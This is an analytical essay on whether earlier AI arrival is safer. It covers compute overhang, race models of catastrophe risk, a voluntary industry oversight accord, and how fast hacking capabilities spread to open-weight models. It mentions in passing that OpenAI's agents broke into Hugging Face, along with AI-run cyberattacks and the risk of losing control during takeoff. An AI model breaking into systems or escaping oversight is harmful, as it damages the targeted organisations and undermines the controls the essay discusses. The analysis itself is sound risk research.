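Anthropic doesn't seem to have many unused chips. It told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models. Tom's Hardware estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the spending, down from at most 44% a year earlier.

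If Anthropic cut off every customer and moved that compute into research, its research compute would rise by a factor of about 1.5, and by the square-root rule research would run about 23% faster. The same move a year earlier would have made research about 39% faster, so this reserve has shrunk. Some internal use isn't research, so the true figures are probably a bit higher. In Gan's model, a developer that raises its research share from 50% to 95% shortens takeoff from 18 months to 14.6. That jump is noticeable but much smaller than the eightfold one in the opening example.

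Other companies' chips add to the reserve. Anthropic signed deals in 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that an earlier version of the arrangement was largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, which suggests that large amounts of compute can move from one company to another within a few months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic while building rival models, and could want some of it back if their own models suddenly became much more valuable to run.

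Unused money is harder to judge. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its compute bill in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, so the cash would last nearly six years at that rate. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver, more than four times the second-quarter rate. Most of the cash therefore already has a use, and the chips it will pay for are on order.

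A ban on frontier training would not by itself stop the delivery of those orders. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and Reuters found that for about 80% of this, it either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warns against comparing this total with later, higher ones, which count different things, but deliveries would continue on any of these counts. Gan's assumption that compute keeps growing during a pause looks sound, at least for the first few years.

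Limited access to electricity may slow the growth of computing power. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. In its filing, Anthropic warns of late power connections and possible shortages of chips and other equipment. Such delays make unused money less dangerous, because a developer cannot quickly turn it into working compute. But if chips arrive on time and electricity does not, the chips pile up in storage and all become available when the power comes on.

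This suggests that a developer in Anthropic's position could use very little extra compute within weeks but a great deal within two years. That supports Altman on the narrow question of hardware, because if AI research were automated soon, developers would probably be short of chips for the first months of takeoff. The shortage would not last, since Anthropic alone has reserved another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. One company's accounts aren't enough to establish this for the whole industry, and they provide almost no evidence about undiscovered algorithms.

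### Signs that the overhang is growing or shrinking

Most of the hardware reserve is observable, at least in companies that publish accounts.

| What to watch | Overhang is growing if | Overhang is shrinking if |
|---|---|---|
| How developers divide their compute | A larger share serves customers | A larger share goes to research |
| The market for rented chips | Prices fall and chips stand idle | Developers turn customers away |
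| Time from ordering chips to running them | It falls from 12–18 months to a few months | It grows |
| Power for new data centres | Chips wait in storage for a connection | Waiting chips get power and go into frontier research |
| Deliveries during a pause in training | They continue | They stop, and older chips wear out |

A shorter wait for chips adds to the overhang only if developers have money left to spend, so interpreting the third row requires knowing how much cash they have and how much they have already committed to spend.

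Undiscovered algorithms can't be counted, but prices give a rough hint of how many remain. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through greater efficiency and partly through a lower price. If efficiency gains of that size keep coming, many improvements probably remain. A developer whose compute stayed constant for several months while AI did much of its research would provide better evidence. If its models kept improving at the same pace as before, a shortage of chips would do little to slow a takeoff, and Altman's argument would be much weaker.

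## How many developers would have to hold back

Spare compute would matter less if developers agreed not to use it. Altman also wanted a short timeline because he thought it would make such an agreement easier to reach. How many developers would have to agree today depends on how much training compute a model needs to count as frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, lists 33 models that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Sorting the list by company and country gives a different number of developers for each cut-off.

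| Compute used for the developer's largest model | Developers | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | Anthropic, xAI | None | None |
| Over a tenth of the largest training run on the list | 5 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | None | None |
| At least 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI | Aramco (Saudi Arabia), Mistral (France) |

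Five is probably the best count of developers at the frontier. The count of two is too low, because Epoch has no compute estimates for several OpenAI and Google models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that may well have passed 10²⁶. Those gaps don't affect the count of five, which already includes both companies. The count of twelve includes companies that have largely stopped competing, such as Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

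The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the counts at the fixed cut-offs are too low for today. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's best in January 2025, isn't among the 33. The list is therefore not grounds for leaving China out of an agreement. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States owned about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

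### Whether waiting adds developers

In 2023 Hadshar and Lintz thought the number of frontier developers might grow, and by a fixed cut-off it has grown fast. At the end of 2023 only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had announced a model on Epoch's list, and about 18 months later twelve companies had. Some newcomers' founders came from older companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI.

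Forecasts that use fixed compute thresholds show this rise continuing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Both forecasts count models, and one developer can train many.

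But a fixed cut-off soon falls far behind the frontier. Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, two years after xAI's Grok-3, the largest run on the list, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only about 1% as much compute as the largest run at that time. The number of models near the frontier, meaning those with over a tenth of the largest run's compute, has grown by only 11% a year since 2010. If the number of developers grows at the same rate, today's five become about six in two years, eight in five years and fourteen in ten. On that trend, if AI arrived two years earlier, about one fewer developer would have to agree to hold back.

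Even this slow growth is uncertain. Epoch calls the historical trend weak, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 models near the frontier. The low figure comes from a scenario in which only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters of chips. In the middle scenario, such a cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, which few companies could afford. If rising costs and mergers reduce the number of developers, waiting would leave fewer to persuade.

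The two counts matter at different stages of an agreement. At first, only the developers near the frontier have to sign. But if they agree to train nothing above a set limit, that limit gets cheaper to reach every year, and the agreement has to bind everyone who can reach it. That group grows at the faster rate, so having few developers helps a short agreement much more than a long one, whenever the agreement begins.

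### Why more rivals take more risk

Many models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random amount of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0, where the team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

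If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses

safety = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if the result is above 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger only matters to the team if it wins, and with more rivals it probably won't, so recklessness costs it less.

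Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, the less skilled teams take more risks, but they rarely win when there are many teams. When skill matters a lot (μ = 5) and enmity is moderate (*e* = 0.5), the model gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how developers divide their resources between speed and safety. When more developers share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Beyond a critical number of developers, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving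 each developer more resources makes the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. This complicates the overhang argument, which treats extra compute as a danger.

Gan adds rivals to the takeoff model from the previous section. Each developer picks one share of its compute for capability research and keeps it throughout takeoff. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. A developer that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

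| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18-month figure is the same assumption as before. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would put half of their compute into research. The 69-month figure follows from the model, but it requires developers to stop capability research almost completely. If the common rule is allowed to delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule without that limit lowers it to about 4%.

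In the model, going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69. Going from five to four changes nothing, because both groups already spend as much on research as the model allows. Having fewer developers therefore helps mainly if it makes a common rule easier to reach. Altman claims that it does, but none of these models tests this because none includes negotiation.

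### Stopping when rivals may not have stopped

Developers also need to know what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. The risk of disaster rises as the technology advances and disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance further. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop as well.

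If the news arrives late, each firm wants to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, so both go past the ceiling. When the delay is short, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay. When the delay is very long, both firms may race forever, and disaster becomes certain.

The result for immediate observation also holds for more than two firms. On this model, five developers who can watch each other's training could stop more safely than two who can't. But each extra developer might refuse to stop whatever the others do. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 10% with one rival, 34% with four, and 69% with eleven.

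Permanent stopping is a strong assumption, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops it. In its model, two firms can slow down, pause and resume, while safety improves at a steady rate they don't control. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. The firms care only about profit, so they will hold back to the pace of safety only if doing so is profitable.

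Suppose racing side by side raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as they do. If both slowed down to match safety, each would give up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. They would gain from slowing down only if racing carried an effective disaster risk of at least 10% a year. That is a very high threshold, though firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower risk.

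Firms may not slow down even when doing so would benefit them. For a middle range of risk, racing and slowing down can both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In that range, an agreement could help by changing those expectations, even without penalties. Hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Since developers use models internally before releasing them, an agreement that covered only released models would not solve this problem.

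### One developer's restraint and the White House accord

A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction from a rule that bound all three.

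Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. In their model, rivals slow down in response to a credible promise of slower and safer development. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up instead. When all developers are racing about equally and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where *n* is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival always slows. With three, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times as much, and with five, more than 15 times. If this is right, setting an example works best among very few developers, which is a reason to act while the number is low.

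On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are the five American frontier developers counted above plus Nvidia, so the accord was close to the small agreement Altman had in mind. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

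For that reason, Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. He also calculates that if it led every developer to raise the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. These safer developers would race harder, putting 75% of their compute into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but wouldn't limit how fast each company could go.

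This seems right about the accord as written, but the model leaves out ways audits could affect speed. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw might persuade a board to delay an AI model. Rivals could also use audits to check whether a company has slowed down, although the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to slow research would probably raise more, since agreements among a few large companies to produce less are suspect under competition law.

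### An experiment with two players

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved it by 1.5 and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, and the player in front when it ended won a prize.

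A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers looked at how the state of the race affected people only afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

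The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant without players' first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe is faster.

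Real developers have boards, lawyers and much more time to think than the game's players did. A player's recklessness also couldn't ruin the opponent, whereas a catastrophe at one developer could harm everyone. The imitation result still matters for a small group of developers, because one company's decision to cut corners could spread to the rest. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a larger group would behave worse.

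### Close rivals and distant ones

The danger also depends on how far apart developers are, so a few closely matched developers can be more dangerous than a larger number with a clear leader. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows everyone's skill, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, because any more would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. With enmity at 1, two teams separated by 0.1 face a 90% chance of disaster, while five teams with a leader 0.6 ahead face a 40% chance.

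Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found a similar effect in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn that they are close. Their model also includes luck, so the better team doesn't always win. The race is usually safer when a small lead has less effect on who wins.

This weakens the case for a short timeline if AI arrives while the leading developers are still about equally capable. But takeoff itself may separate them. In Gan's takeoff equations, a developer three months behind is only about halfway through the range of capability when the leader reaches the end of it. The leader could use some of that lead to work on safety if it knew how large the lead was.

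There are good reasons to doubt that larger gaps between developers make a race safer. Gaps usually shrink as teams are added, so a large field is rarely widely spread. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ at 1, the average lead is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. The model also ignores the danger from losing teams. A developer far behind could still lose control of a powerful system, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that a race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters.

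Evenly matched rivals can also restrain each other. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, two such firms advance together no faster than safety does. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may run some way ahead of safety before pausing. Gan gives an extreme case in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then gain a lead by racing, so all slow to the pace of a common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication and keep some research private, and the published findings would reach foreign rivals too.

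Having similar technology can lead developers either to rush or to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms deciding whether to release AI now or test it first. The more alike their technologies are, the more likely the firms are to rush, since both products will probably turn out safe and the first to release gains the larger market. But if testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to release first so it can learn from the other's mistakes. The model covers release dates, so it is less informative about how fast developers train new systems in private.

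A merger between the two leading developers would avoid much of this disagreement, because it would both reduce the number of rivals and widen the lead over the third developer. Armstrong and colleagues considered encouraging mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. A merger would concentrate power and might well break competition law, but it wouldn't require AI to arrive any sooner.

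## How far dangerous capabilities will have spread

An agreement among frontier developers controls a dangerous capability only while nobody else has it. The third argument for a shorter timeline is that if AI arrives soon, fewer rivals and criminals will have dangerous models by then. Capabilities spread by five main routes.

1. Open-weight release. Most Chinese developers publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back.

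2. Independent rediscovery. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days later. It became the second model to complete one of the British government's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

3. Copying from model outputs, or distillation. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This is cheap, but the copy learns only from what the stronger model will show it. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if the American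 models refused to write such attacks for the public, leaving few examples to copy.

4. Theft of weights. A thief gets the whole capability at once, without having to catch up. Securing weights against a well-funded state is slow work, so this route is more likely to be open if AI arrives soon.

5. Falling running costs. People may be able to download a model long before they can afford to run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

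### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight release is the easiest route to measure, since open and closed models both have public release dates. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap using Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

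The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that developers cannot prepare for. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. Developers also keep some of their best closed models private.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that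 would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has since produced a newer figure, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI has also repeated its comparison for cyber skills alone (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks again at general ability.

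| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills of open and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of the best open model on its release day | 64 days |

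The 64-day gap looks low compared with Epoch's average partly because Raschka measured it on the day the open model came out, when the gap is smallest. By 3 December, 29 days later, the same model was 93 days behind. Epoch's average includes the time between releases. The release-day figure is more useful for someone preparing a defence, because the capability becomes public that day.

The lag also depends on how much of an attack the model has to carry out. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it completed only three of the 13 multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese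 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The skill of finding a single flaw seems to spread faster than the ability to carry out a whole attack, and a November test by the company Vals also fits this pattern. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a DeepSeek model met 73% of all goals and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%, but in the harder of two scenarios the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27.

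### Why the arrival date drops out

Suppose a closed model appears that can break into hospital networks, and open-weight models can do the same four months later. Hospitals start repairing their systems when the closed model appears and need nine months to finish.

| | Closed model appears in January 2028 | Closed model appears in January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models can do it | May 2028 | May 2033 |
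| Hospitals finish their repairs | October 2028 | October 2033 |
| Time without protection | 5 months | 5 months |

If the capability appears at date *A*, open models have it at *A* + *L* and the defence is ready at *A* + *D*, where *L* and *D* are in months. The unprotected period is *D* − *L*, which doesn't depend on *A*. An earlier arrival therefore doesn't give defenders any longer between the first warning and public release.

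Other changes could close the five-month gap.

| Change | Open models have it in month | Defence is ready in month | Months without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Open-weight developers delay release by two weeks | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Only defenders can use the closed model for its first five months, and other developers need its public outputs to catch up | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The same restriction, but other developers find the capability themselves | 4 | 9 | 5 |
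| Defenders work twice as fast | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Defenders start five months before the closed model appears | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The two-week delay is far too short, but it is realistic. Z.ai held back the public release of GLM-5.3 for about that long to do more security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

Giving defenders a head start could close the whole gap, but only if other developers depend on copying. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview so quickly that OpenAI almost certainly developed GPT-5.5's abilities independently. A head start is also hard to keep secret. In November 2026 Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings about a type of encryption, and rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before it published them (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond*). The experts found no practical break in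 the encryption standards in use.

Faster repairs help only if they reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so the nine months have to include the time it takes to install the repair.

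The date when a dangerous model arrives matters only for defences that can be started before then, and for those a longer timeline is better. Hospitals, for example, can make backups and separate their networks today. Suppose this work takes nine months and open models gain the dangerous capability four months after the first closed model. If the closed model is six months away, open models will have the capability in month 10, a month after the hospitals finish. If the closed model is only two months away, open models will have it in month 6, three months before the hospitals finish.

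### When earlier arrival would help

Even for those defences, an earlier date would help if the lag were shrinking each year. Suppose *L* falls by one month a year while *D* stays the same. Arrival two years earlier would then give defenders two extra months. But if AI tools also make defenders one month faster each year, the two effects cancel out.

The lag shows no clear sign of shrinking. AISI's figures fell after 2025, while Epoch's rose slightly. The results of older comparisons depend heavily on the test. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* On Raschka's index, the same model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier at release.

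Earlier arrival could also help if fewer people could afford to run the model. But running a model for a cyberattack currently costs little. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, almost anyone can rent a model from a hosting company.

Running a large open model privately is harder than using one through a hosting company. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the top model in Mozilla's comparison. High hardware costs therefore mainly restrict private use, which nobody can monitor, whereas a hosting company can watch for attacks and ban customers.

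High running costs could still be a valuable restriction. Suppose 10,000 groups can afford to run a dangerous model privately, and one in 5,000 would use it for an attack. On average, there would be two attackers. If only 100 groups could afford it, the average would be 0.02. Epoch's figure for how long frontier performance takes to reach consumer hardware is up to a year, so a defence that takes nine months to prepare might be ready before the number of groups grows much. If the defence takes three years, high running costs would help only at the beginning.

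Cost is most likely to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities if AI arrives early because of heavy spending, which tends to produce large models that need many expensive chips. If AI arrives early because algorithms improved or the task was easier than expected, it might run on modest hardware from the start.

A shorter timeline also gives criminals less time to practise with weaker models. They have already begun, and in August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. If the first really dangerous model arrived in ten years, many groups would have tools and experience ready for it, but probably fewer would if it arrived in two. This seems to be an advantage of early arrival, though defenders would also have less time to practise.

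### Defenders need practice too

If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects governments and industries outside software to be making little use of AI. If that happened in 2035 instead, organisations would have had most of a decade to get used to AI and would be better equipped to adopt stronger systems. People could also use AI to work out which policies serve their interests and to coordinate on them. But wider use of AI would bring more AI-generated misinformation and let more people develop biological weapons, so Forethought only weakly prefers it.

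Cybersecurity provides some evidence for this view. Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos Preview. A study quoted by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies that had no access. By that comparison, the 13 disclosed about 120% more security flaws than they would have without access, and their own security teams went from finding about 4 a month to 32. The increase was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China, and Anthropic had chosen the participants, so the 120% figure probably overstates the effect.

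This success came from selective access and did not require publishing the model's weights. A model can be widely used without open weights. A government can use a hosted model to improve its decisions while the developer can still block misuse.

Open weights can still help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The reason given is that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

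The evidence so far is inconclusive. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the costly changes ahead.

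GLM-5.3 may also have been a weaker test than he thought. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. A Mythos leak in April would also have given defenders several months less to prepare than they had before GLM-5.3 came out.

The case for wider spread is much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers, but a vaccine needs development, testing, factories and people willing to take it. If a biological defence takes 36 months and open models gain the dangerous capability after four, people are unprotected for 32 months. If wide use of AI cuts the defence time by a quarter, to 27 months, they are still unprotected for 23 months, during which one successful attack could kill millions.

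People most worried about biological misuse can therefore accept that AI helps defenders and still oppose releasing these capabilities. Papadatos thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities at all. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that removing a model's safeguards also exposes its biological knowledge. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields, so biological capabilities may take more or less than four to seven months to spread.

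Forethought's preference for spreading AI capabilities more widely seems reasonable for everyday uses and for much of cyber defence, but it doesn't justify openly releasing a model that could help someone design a pandemic pathogen.

### Fewer years of exposure

There may be a period when AI is good enough to help someone make a biological weapon but not yet good enough to prevent an attack. If every year in that period carries some risk, a shorter period is safer. For example, if the risk were 0.5% a year, the total risk would be 4.9% over ten years and 1.5% over three.

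Forethought calls this yearly danger "state risk" and includes great-power war as well as pandemics. It also considers how many people could cause a disaster. If 1,000 people have the skill to make a weapon during a five-year period, that is 5,000 person-years of exposure. If the skill spreads to 2,000 people and the period lasts ten years, it is 20,000. Longer timelines can increase both the number of people and the length of the period, though they also leave more time to put protective policies and technology in place.

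Forethought's two contributors each guessed the chance of avoiding such catastrophes over the next century, assuming that AI does not take over and nobody gains extreme power. Their figures were 97% and 98.5% if fully automated AI research arrives by 2027, and 96% and 97% if it arrives by 2035. By these guesses, early arrival raises the chance by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, but it lowers the chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power by 4 to 6.4 points. Forethought says that small changes to its method could reverse its overall ranking of timelines, so these numbers mainly reflect how its contributors weigh the considerations against each other.

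The exposure argument also requires the time between the arrival of dangerous AI and protective AI to become shorter. If dangerous AI would arrive in 2030 and protective AI in 2034, the gap is still four years if both arrive two years earlier. Getting protective AI earlier reduces exposure only to the extent that its arrival moves up by more than that of dangerous AI. In a slow takeoff, protective AI takes longer to follow dangerous AI, which weakens the argument.

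In Gan's takeoff model, starting takeoff 12 months earlier brings its end forward by only 3.4 months. If the danger has already begun and lasts until takeoff ends, with a risk of 0.5% a year, the earlier start removes about 0.14 percentage points of risk. This argument favours reaching protective AI quickly, so it gives little support to Altman's preferred combination of a short timeline and a slow takeoff.

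A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* thought that other existential risks were much smaller than the extra AI risk from hurrying, but would support faster AI if biological risk turned out to be much larger. By Gan's figures, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays its end by 5.2 months and lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 4.7 percentage points. The yearly biological risk would have to be roughly 11% for the added risk during the delay to cancel that benefit. The threshold would be lower for someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff is much less likely to end in disaster than the 75% Gan assumes. If the pause lowered the risk by only 0.47 points, a yearly biological risk of about 1.1% would be enough.

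## How long rival states could answer a broken agreement

Pausing AI development is harder for two rival countries than for one company because each country must worry that the other will secretly continue. In a verified pause between the United States and China, both would stop making frontier AI more capable, and each could check that the other had stopped. Whether such a pause is easier to arrange soon or later depends largely on the response window, the time a country has to act after its rival secretly resumes development.

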